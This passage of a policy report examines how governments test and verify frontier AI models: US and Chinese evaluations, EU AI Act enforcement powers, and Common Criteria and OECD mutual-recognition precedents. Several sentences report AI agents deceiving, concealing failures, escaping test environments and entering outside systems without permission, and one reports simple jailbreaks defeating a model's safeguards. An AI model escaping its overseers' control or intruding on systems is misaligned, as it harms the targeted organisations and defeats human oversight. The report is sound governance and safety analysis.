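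It is harder to tell whether the two sides agree about a particular model, because CAISI compares Chinese models with leading American models, while the Shanghai laboratory compares models with a fixed level of danger. A model can be below the yellow line for cyber offence and also well behind GPT-5, and neither result confirms or contradicts the other. CAISI's results can be compared more directly with those of the Chinese developers. Their results matched on the public tests that CAISI repeated, but they differed over which tests to use.

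### Open weights and closed models

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and running them on servers it controlled. It could repeat any test as often as it liked, and Z.ai could not watch, change the model or withdraw it. A tester in Shanghai can do the same with an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but the strongest American models are closed. Outside testers must send questions to the developer's service, and the developer can refuse them access or alter the model. The US government could also forbid the developer to serve foreigners.

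Permission also affects the results. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The public versions of such models have these safeguards on. A Chinese laboratory limited to public versions would meet refusals that CAISI did not, and would probably underestimate what the American models can do.

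Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to trusted users who defend computer systems, because the model is good at building exploits. The British institute could test it only because Anthropic agreed. On ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, CAISI recorded 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2. A Chinese institute would need Anthropic's consent to repeat the Mythos Preview test, but it could repeat the GLM-5.2 test without that consent.

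Chinese developers can also withhold their weights, which leaves outside testers with less evidence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American testers reported on the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete the attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

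The two governments therefore have different reasons to want an agreement. Washington already knows a lot about what released Chinese models can do, so it would use inspection mainly to learn about unreleased ones. Beijing would gain more from a simple right to test. But if Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, as American companies do, Washington would lose much of what it now learns without an agreement.

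### Tests by a competitor

A Chinese official could fairly object that CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that American AI dominates. CAISI's current mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. Private testers may have a stake as well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They published the study for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

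The usual reply is that others can repeat the tests. CAISI publishes its settings, compute limits and statistical method, and it committed in advance to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used the prompt Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. It also reported findings that did not fit Lutnick's message, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI, using its own set of short tasks, likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, Reuters reported.

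The reply works less well for the tests that CAISI keeps private, including PortBench, the hijacking test and the questions on biology and hacking, which produced some of the least flattering results for Chinese models. Harack and colleagues recommend such secrecy, but it prevents a Chinese laboratory from checking the scores. Scores on public tests can also vary. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, and two weeks later the joint assessment of Kimi K3 put it at 24%. The published figures seem reliable enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but they are a weaker basis for a treaty limit that a model might miss by three points.

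### Behind the released model

CAISI tested Z.ai's weights but not the company's online service, and warns that the service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how Z.ai filters requests or deals with customers who misuse the model. The weights may also behave differently when others host them, because anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

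Outside tests give only hints about training. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after testers had told it not to, which suggests that the code was in its training data. The testers could not tell from this whether Z.ai had included the code to raise the model's scores, or how much computing power the training had used.

The lag in months is measured between release dates, so unreleased models distort it too. A company that finishes a model and keeps it for internal use for half a year will look half a year further behind than it is. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, outsiders could test what was eventually released, but they could not see what the company had found during the delay, what it had changed, or what result would have made it cancel the release.

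Accidents inside a company are just as hard to detect. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control, as agents at American companies had. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a foreign laboratory with a copy of the weights could not detect an escape at the developer's own site.

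## The EU's power to examine AI models, and the rules in the other five

Since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act took effect, the European Commission has been able to test AI models and question the companies that built them, whereas a laboratory that downloads a foreign model can only test it. The Commission's powers cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so they are the closest any of the six comes to inspecting a foreign developer. The Act gives the United States and China no right to examine European companies such as Mistral in return. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

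### Which models the strict rules cover

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to belong in this class, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Belfield estimates that GPT-4's training used twice that amount.

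The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This lets it cover models that were fine-tuned with little compute and so fall below the threshold. It can also amend the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan the size of a training run before starting it, so the notice should often arrive during training. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. The developer also supplies the compute figure itself. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as carrying systemic risk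 once it learns that the model exists. It can easily learn of a released model, but would struggle to learn of one known only inside the company.

### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security, the risks on the Commission's list include cyber attacks, manipulation, loss of control over a model, harm to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The Act gives little detail on how to test for these risks, and a voluntary code provides much of what is missing. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often need methods that are at least state-of-the-art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk. They treat evaluation as continuing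 throughout a model's life, and agree to keep checking whether their safeguards work.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access that developers must give them, which can include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. CAISI had similar access when it tested closed American models with their filters switched off.

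A company can skip the outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could be easy to meet, because few organisations can do this work and it has been unclear who qualifies, though the European Commission has been developing the requirements with experts. The company chooses the evaluator, so a suspicious foreign government would probably give the result less weight than one from the Commission's own testers.

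Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so.

### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers only if these are not enough. The mildest of these powers is the request for information, which relies on the company's own account. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

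Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly, but it must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Office may do so to judge compliance, if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can investigate risks without first requesting information, so an alert from the scientific panel could lead straight to a test.

The Commission can demand access through APIs, the interfaces by which other programs send requests to a model, or by further technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, sets out those means. Evaluators may get the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and may be able to inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They may see everything that the developer's own employees can.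 The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a company cannot provide access too slow for thousands of test runs.

The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to protect the integrity and confidentiality of a test. This helps keep the questions secret, as Harack and colleagues advise. But the developer has less evidence of its own if it disputes the result or suspects that an evaluator copied something.

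The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. It can still appoint someone who has had such a contract, but these conditions could rule out some of the people best able to do the tests, because specialist evaluators often work under contract to developers. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain secure systems, and the developer can object to a particular expert if it gives reasons.

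None of these provisions explicitly grants a right to enter a company's premises. Access to the hosting infrastructure might involve a visit, but the Commission could also arrange it remotely. The AI Office therefore has broad rights to examine a model it knows about, but no explicit right to search a data centre in person for unknown models.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 and, where necessary, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can face a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model because users would still have their copies.

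Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The maximum is the same whether the company breaks a safety rule, gives misleading answers or refuses to let the Commission examine its model. A company that expected an examination to uncover something damaging might prefer to refuse and pay the fine, unless it also feared losing the European market.

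Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards make the process fairer, but they also make it slow compared with the few months between frontier models.

### The first requests

Within a month, the Commission had used its power to request information. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the Commission had demanded answers from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from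 the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later date is probably when Virkkunen publicly confirmed the requests.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

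The letters went to developers of general-purpose models under Article 91, and a developer that fails to comply can be fined. The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient, because for some AI systems the Act does not oblige a company to answer a simple request.

The Commission at first declined to name the recipients or their countries, as Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission has thus asked American and Chinese developers for evidence under the same law. Neither a voluntary network nor a bilateral dialogue could oblige them to provide such evidence.

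The requests followed accidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI agents left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. On 6 November, after the first replies had arrived, the AI Office sent the two companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office had asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe.

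Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A request for information can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed, but an evaluator with access to the company's logs might find them.

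By early December, there was no public sign that the European Commission had used its power to examine a model or had fined a developer. The Commission was still gathering ideas on deeper access. Its *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who would work inside a developer with employee-like access.

### Models that are not on the market

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal test. Zhang Ying's legal commentary for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company also becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market. Zhang argues that it is therefore open to dispute whether the duties to evaluate, secure and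 report apply while a model is still in the laboratory.

The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. The duty to notify can arise during training. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that a company can place a model on the market by building it into a system for its own use. The exception for internal use applies only if the use is not essential to any product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and the model poses no systemic risk. Frontier models fail the last condition. But the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so a model used only at a company's offices in California could still fall outside the rules.

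OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents anyway. The legal point can stay unsettled while companies cooperate, but a company with more to hide could take it to court. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and so leaves out much of what rival governments would most want to inspect in each other's AI.

### The objection to the EU's reach

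Critics object, with some justification, that the Commission is regulating companies outside the EU. It can base a fine on worldwide sales and demand weights and source code that a company keeps in San Francisco or Hangzhou. If it requires a new safeguard, the developer may find it easier to change the model for everyone than to maintain a separate European version. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules aimed at American companies. Help Net Security expects the new enforcement powers to add to the tension.

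The European Commission says its powers depend on access to the European market. According to its *General FAQ*, a foreign company comes under the rules when it first makes a model available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. A company can therefore avoid the rules by not offering its models there. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a company entering the market must first appoint a representative in the EU who holds copies of its documents and deals with the AI Office.

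Market access is a good argument for EU jurisdiction over a company that sells subscriptions to Europeans. It is weaker for an open-weight developer, which may put a file on a global website and earn nothing in Europe. The Commission would also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European revenue or assets. And the argument does not address the security worries an American official might have, since every foreign evaluator with access to the weights is one more person who could leak them.

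### Rules in the other five

The United States has no equivalent federal power, and CAISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which added voluntary promises about internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so the main risks to a company that broke it would be embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

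American states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a total that includes later retraining, according to Huxiu. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, including models they may never sell. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

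New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Huxiu, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies when a model is developed as well as when it is released. Huxiu also describes annual third-party audits as one way state laws reach the training process. SB 53 does not require such audits, and neither California nor New York gives officials their own right to test a model.

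Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, sets out the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to do it, but officials can ask about its training data and algorithms, and can suspend the service.

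These measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, leaving much the same gap as the AI Act. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. Beijing learns little about the leading American models from filings, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

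In the UK, the AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models in depth but no statutory power to demand one. The government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by September 2026. The institute can test a model before release if the developer agrees, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Otherwise it has to wait for the public version.

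Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to encourage the use of AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies guidance. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute can test open-weight models freely, as it did with GLM-5.3. For other models, it relies on the developer's goodwill.

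South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest of the five to the European model. Its detailed rules set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Officials who suspect a violation can enter a company's offices and inspect its records, a right that the EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not explicitly grant. The law also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But the highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

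| State | Who tests | Which models | Before release? | Access for officials | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | CAISI | Models that developers offer; any open-weight model | By agreement | Whatever the developer grants | None |
| California and New York | The developer | Above 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Report due at release | Published documents and reports to the state | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
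| China | The developer or a contractor | Public services that could influence opinion | Yes | Test results, explanations of data and algorithms | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Models that developers offer; any open-weight model | By agreement | Whatever the developer grants | None |
| Japan | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Mainly released models | No duty | Open weights, or by agreement | None |
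| South Korea | The developer | Above 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | Throughout the system's life | Risk assessments; entry to offices if officials suspect a violation | Up to 30 million won |

Only the EU combines wide legal access to models with a serious penalty, and it has yet to use the two together. South Korea has a right of entry, but its fine is too small to matter much to a large developer. The British institute has access to some of the most sensitive models in the world but cannot impose fines.

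### Where the rules overlap and conflict

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP crosses the compute thresholds in the EU, California and South Korea, and could use one record of its training for all three. By Belfield's estimate, a model the size of GPT-4 would cross only the EU threshold.

The risks tested overlap more than the thresholds do. Cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons appear in the Commission's list of risks, California's definition of catastrophic risk, China's Framework 2.0 and the work of the American and British institutes. The first three also include loss of control. Most of these laws require developers to assess a risk but don't prescribe the questions, so governments could adopt a common test for cyber or biological capability without rewriting the laws.

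Many countries have limited means to support such a test. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Most countries were well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it could miss confidential testing. It recommends that governments coordinate evaluations to produce comparable evidence, which is close to what the Network has attempted. The recommendation comes from a group with many Chinese members.

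The rules conflict most clearly over political content. The Chinese measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the national standard includes tests for violations. CAISI counts repeating Communist Party narratives as a defect. Training a model to do well on the Chinese questions would probably make it do worse on the American ones. Agreeing on prompts or scoring would not remove this difference, so a common standard would have to leave political content to each state.

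Access to weights could cause another conflict. The Commission can require an American company to give European evaluators access to its weights. If the US government decided those weights were too sensitive to show to foreigners, the company would have to disobey either Washington or the Commission, or leave the European market.

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have made suitable confidentiality arrangements with it. It could therefore share the results of examining an American or Chinese model with regulators in the UK, Japan or South Korea, but the Act does not oblige those countries to accept the results in place of their own tests.

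## Accepting each other's test results: the Common Criteria and OECD precedents

Governments already rely on many safety tests that they did not run. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which covers the security of IT products, a firewall certified in France can count as certified in Japan. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, German regulators will accept a rat study from an Indian laboratory when they assess a chemical. In both arrangements, states agree on how to test and then check each other's testers so that they don't have to repeat the tests.

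### Certificates for IT security

The Common Criteria are a standard way of describing what a product should protect and how thoroughly someone has checked it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish them as ISO/IEC 15408. A company that wants a certificate writes down its security claims for the product and pays a laboratory to test them. The laboratory needs a licence from a national certification scheme, which reviews its work and issues the certificate. The Common Criteria website lists 18 countries whose schemes can issue certificates and another 18 that only accept them.

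The depth of the test depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. At EAL2, the laboratory works mainly from a description of the design and the developer's own test results, and adds some tests and simple attacks. At EAL4, it also reads at least part of the source code. A higher level means that the laboratory has seen more evidence, but the product isn't necessarily more secure, because the developer chooses many of the claims that the laboratory tests.

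An American company can show its code to an American laboratory and then sell the product in Japan without a Japanese official reading the code. Mutual recognition therefore exposes fewer secrets than mutual inspection would, but it requires the Japanese to trust the American scheme, which they do largely because of peer assessment. Before a scheme can issue certificates that others recognise, experts from other schemes observe its staff conducting real evaluations, and they return periodically to check that its standards have not fallen. A government can still refuse to recognise a certificate for equipment that will handle classified information.

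### Why recognition narrowed in 2014

Participants used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. Under the revised arrangement of September 2014, they do this only when the laboratory has followed a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements and test instructions that governments, companies and laboratories write together for one class of product. For other products the limit is EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's BSI. Other participants still recognise an EAL5 certificate issued without such a profile, but only for the checks that belong to EAL2.

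The participants had decided on this course in 2012. According to the CCRA's *Vision Statement*, they wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly raising their price or delaying their release, and to base recognition on a level that every participant could achieve. They also wanted "comparable, reproducible" results, which suggests that earlier results had not always been so. Cisco complained more bluntly in *CC Embrace Reform Extend* that evaluating laboratories often did not produce consistent results. atsec (2013), which runs such laboratories, blamed the arrangement for never specifying how competent schemes and laboratories had to be or how to oversee them. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Cisco pays for certificates and atsec sells evaluations, but the governments' remedy of detailed instructions for each product class is consistent with their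 criticism. Two governments, which the CCRA does not name, objected to the EAL2 limit.

The remedy was slow. In August 2013, atsec found none of the new kind among the 119 protection profiles on the official list. The first appeared in February 2015, almost two and a half years after the decision, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

A smaller group of European governments, including Spain, Finland and Norway, went further. The SOG-IS (2010) agreement allowed them to recognise each other's certificates above EAL4 for a few kinds of product, such as smart cards. States can evidently accept more of each other's test results when they know each other's laboratories well. The same would probably be true of AI, where the American and British institutes have already tested unreleased models together.

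Participation also costs money. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cyber security centre saw little demand from British developers and thought evaluating individual products had become less important. The UK still accepts other countries' certificates. Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 for lack of resources, rejoined the next year as a country that only accepts certificates, and gained the right to issue them in 2019.

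### The same standard in China

China does not appear on the list of members, but it uses the same standard. The Chinese text, *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (2024), replaced a 2015 edition, and Code of China's *GB/T 18336.2-2024* (2024) marks the new edition as identical to the 2022 ISO/IEC version. The state evaluation centre, CNITSEC, grades products under the Chinese standard and lists "international recognition" among the features of its service. Applicants for the fourth assurance level follow CNITSEC's *分级文档编写指南 EAL4 V2.0*, which uses the same levels and much the same documents as a Western scheme.

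None of this obliges an American or Japanese agency to accept a Chinese certificate, or a Chinese agency to accept theirs. The missing step is peer assessment, since no foreign scheme has followed CNITSEC's staff through an evaluation on behalf of the arrangement. There is also considerable suspicion about the purpose of Chinese reviews. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warns that the government can use standards to press foreign companies into invasive reviews that may require source code, and that regulators may judge Chinese products more secure simply because they are Chinese. An EAL4 evaluation in the West also requires source code, but the company can choose a laboratory in a country it trusts.

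This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the United States and China could adopt identical tests and be no closer to accepting each other's scores.

### Chemical safety data

The OECD system has stronger legal force. A 1981 OECD Council decision requires member states to accept safety data on a chemical from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines describe how to run a particular test, for example how many animals to use and what to measure. The principles are meant to make the study's records trustworthy. They require the laboratory to write a plan before the study begins, put one person in charge, identify the substance, archive the raw data, and have staff who are not involved in the study check the work.

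These rules grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contractor, had invented results for studies that regulators had relied on. Nobody was checking whether the laboratory had done the work, so a good test method would not have prevented this.

Each government therefore runs a monitoring programme. Its inspectors visit laboratories, watch work in progress and compare finished reports with the raw data. Roughly once a decade, inspectors from other countries evaluate the programme on site and observe one of its laboratory inspections. A regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask the monitoring authority in that country to look into it.

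The states accept each other's test data, but each decides for itself how to regulate a chemical, so one regulator can ban a chemical that another allows after reading the same study. This makes the obligation much easier for states to tolerate, and an AI agreement could copy it. Japan could accept a British measurement of a model's hacking ability and still decide for itself how much hacking ability is too much.

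Countries outside the OECD can join, and India, Brazil and South Africa have done so. A newcomer begins as a provisional member, which must accept other countries' data before they have to accept its own. It becomes a full member after a team of foreign inspectors approves its monitoring programme. China has not become a full member. It is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington agreeing to such a probationary period for AI.

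| Party | Common Criteria | OECD chemical data |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues and accepts certificates | Member |
| China | Uses the standard outside the arrangement | Not a full member |
| EU | 16 member states take part; 7 of them issue certificates | Most member states belong |
| United Kingdom | Accepts certificates only | Member |
| Japan | Issues and accepts certificates | Member |
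| South Korea | Issues and accepts certificates | Member |

### A version for AI

The World Internet Conference's assessment of November 2026 recommends that states begin by exchanging methods and testing jointly, and only later explore recognising each other's results. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the assessment with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. All eleven members of the writing group work at Chinese institutions or for the conference, and the contributors include staff of Huawei, Alibaba and the British Standards Institution. The assessment does not represent any government's position.

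Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide verification into three levels. States can review a company's safety commitments and the records of how it kept them, test how its models and systems behave, or use technical means such as hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what software it is running. The Common Criteria and OECD arrangements both rely on records and tests, so their methods could apply to the first two levels. They offer little help with the third, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list only as something to explore.

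The six parties would need common terms before they could recognise each other's tests of hacking ability. "Cyber capability" might mean what a model can do with its safeguards off, or what a user can get out of it with them on. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want evaluators to report these separately. The parties would also have to define what counts as the product. CNITSEC makes applicants list the parts outside an evaluation, such as the operating system a program runs on. An AI institute would similarly have to record whether it tested the bare weights or a service with filters and tools.

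The next step is a written protocol. The Network's July 2026 guide would be a start, but a recognition agreement would have to specify more of the details that changed scores in the joint exercises, including the number of attempts, the token limit and how the software extracts an answer. As in the OECD system, each institute would write its plan before testing and keep every transcript.

The institutes would then all test the same reference models, ideally open-weight ones. They could compare a short digital fingerprint of each file to make sure that their copies are identical. Using one American and one Chinese model would help show whether any institute marks foreign models more harshly.

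Laboratories in other fields compare such results by calculating z = (x − m)/s, where x is one institute's score, m is the average of all the institutes' scores and s is the expected chance variation. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one above 3 or below −3 means that something has gone wrong. With 400 tasks and an average pass rate of 40%, s is √(0.4 × 0.6/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. An institute that reported 43% would have a z of about 1.2, which is satisfactory. One that reported 48% would have a z of about 3.3 and would have to let the others read its transcripts. The formula is lenient here because all the institutes run the same tasks, so chance should separate their scores by less than it assumes.

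A good result on the reference model shows that an institute can run the test, but not that it ran the test honestly on its own country's newest model. The other institutes have no copy of that model, and there is no average score to compare with the reported one. Peer assessment is meant to fill this gap. Visitors would watch a live evaluation of an important model, check the fingerprint of the model file, and compare a sample of transcripts with the reported scores. They would see some secrets, such as the test questions and perhaps the developer's interface, but would not need to see the weights or take them away.

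The parties could then accept each other's measurements, with a date for review, while each kept its own limit. They would still need a rule for scores close to a limit. For example, a state might forbid the release of models that solve more than 50% of the tasks in a test, and a foreign institute might report that a model solved 46% of 400 tasks. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence range would be about 50.1%, so a strict regulator would refuse the model or ask for a longer test, without questioning the institute's work.

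The last step is settling disputes, and the older arrangements offer only modest help with it. The CCRA's members negotiate first and then go to a committee, and none is legally bound to stay in the arrangement. For AI, the obvious procedure is a joint retest with both institutes present, and the doubtful result wouldn't count during the retest. If the model is closed, its developer and the developer's government would have to agree to the retest, and they are most likely to refuse when the doubt is well founded.

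### Where the comparison breaks down

A chemical stays the same for decades, and so do the results of a properly run study. Mutually recognised Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years. But Z.ai launched a successor to GLM-5.2 within about two months of releasing it. If an AI agreement took two and a half years to write each test, as the CCRA did with its first profiles, it would be certifying models that few people still used.

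Small updates are also a problem. When a company changes the menus of a firewall, it can show that the encryption is unchanged, and the scheme can extend the certificate without repeating the full evaluation. Further training may alter weights throughout an AI model, and no one can yet tell from those changes which abilities are unaffected. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend a review after each major version and a new test after any correction. That is reasonable, but someone has to decide which versions are major, and the developer will usually know before anyone else how much has changed.

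AI tests also become less informative once they are published, as GSM8K probably did before the Network's pilot. If a test for dangerous capabilities is public, developers can prepare their models for its questions, and the answers may also leak into the training data and make a weak model look dangerous. Chemistry doesn't have this problem, because publishing a test doesn't change how a chemical behaves. In IT security, publication even helps, because a company that builds its firewall to satisfy a published profile ends up with a better firewall.

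The institutes would have to replace the questions regularly, and they could use the frozen reference models to compare the difficulty of the old and new sets. If a reference model solved 40% of the old tasks but solves only 30% of the new ones, the new set is harder, and the institutes can adjust for that when they compare this year's models with last year's. The reference models would also need replacing every year or so, because an institute that tests a two-year-old model correctly may still fail to bring out the full abilities of a new one that works for days with many tools.

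Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions that no government wants to publish. If an American institute gave its questions to a Chinese one, it would reveal which steps its experts consider difficult. One possible compromise follows the pattern of the two IT agreements. Close allies could recognise each other's results on biological tests, as the European group did with its higher levels, while the wider group, including China, began with cyber tasks that are already public. However, the rivals would then have the least assurance about the capabilities that worry them most.

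Companies pushed for both the Common Criteria and OECD arrangements because repeated tests cost them money. An AI developer subject to rules in the EU, South Korea and California has the same reason to want a single test. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in mainland China, so they would save nothing if Beijing accepted an American result. Belfield proposes a different incentive, in which only states with a certified regime could import advanced chips. This might persuade a country that depends on imports, but it gives the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, no reason of its own to submit to peer assessment.

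### Who could host it

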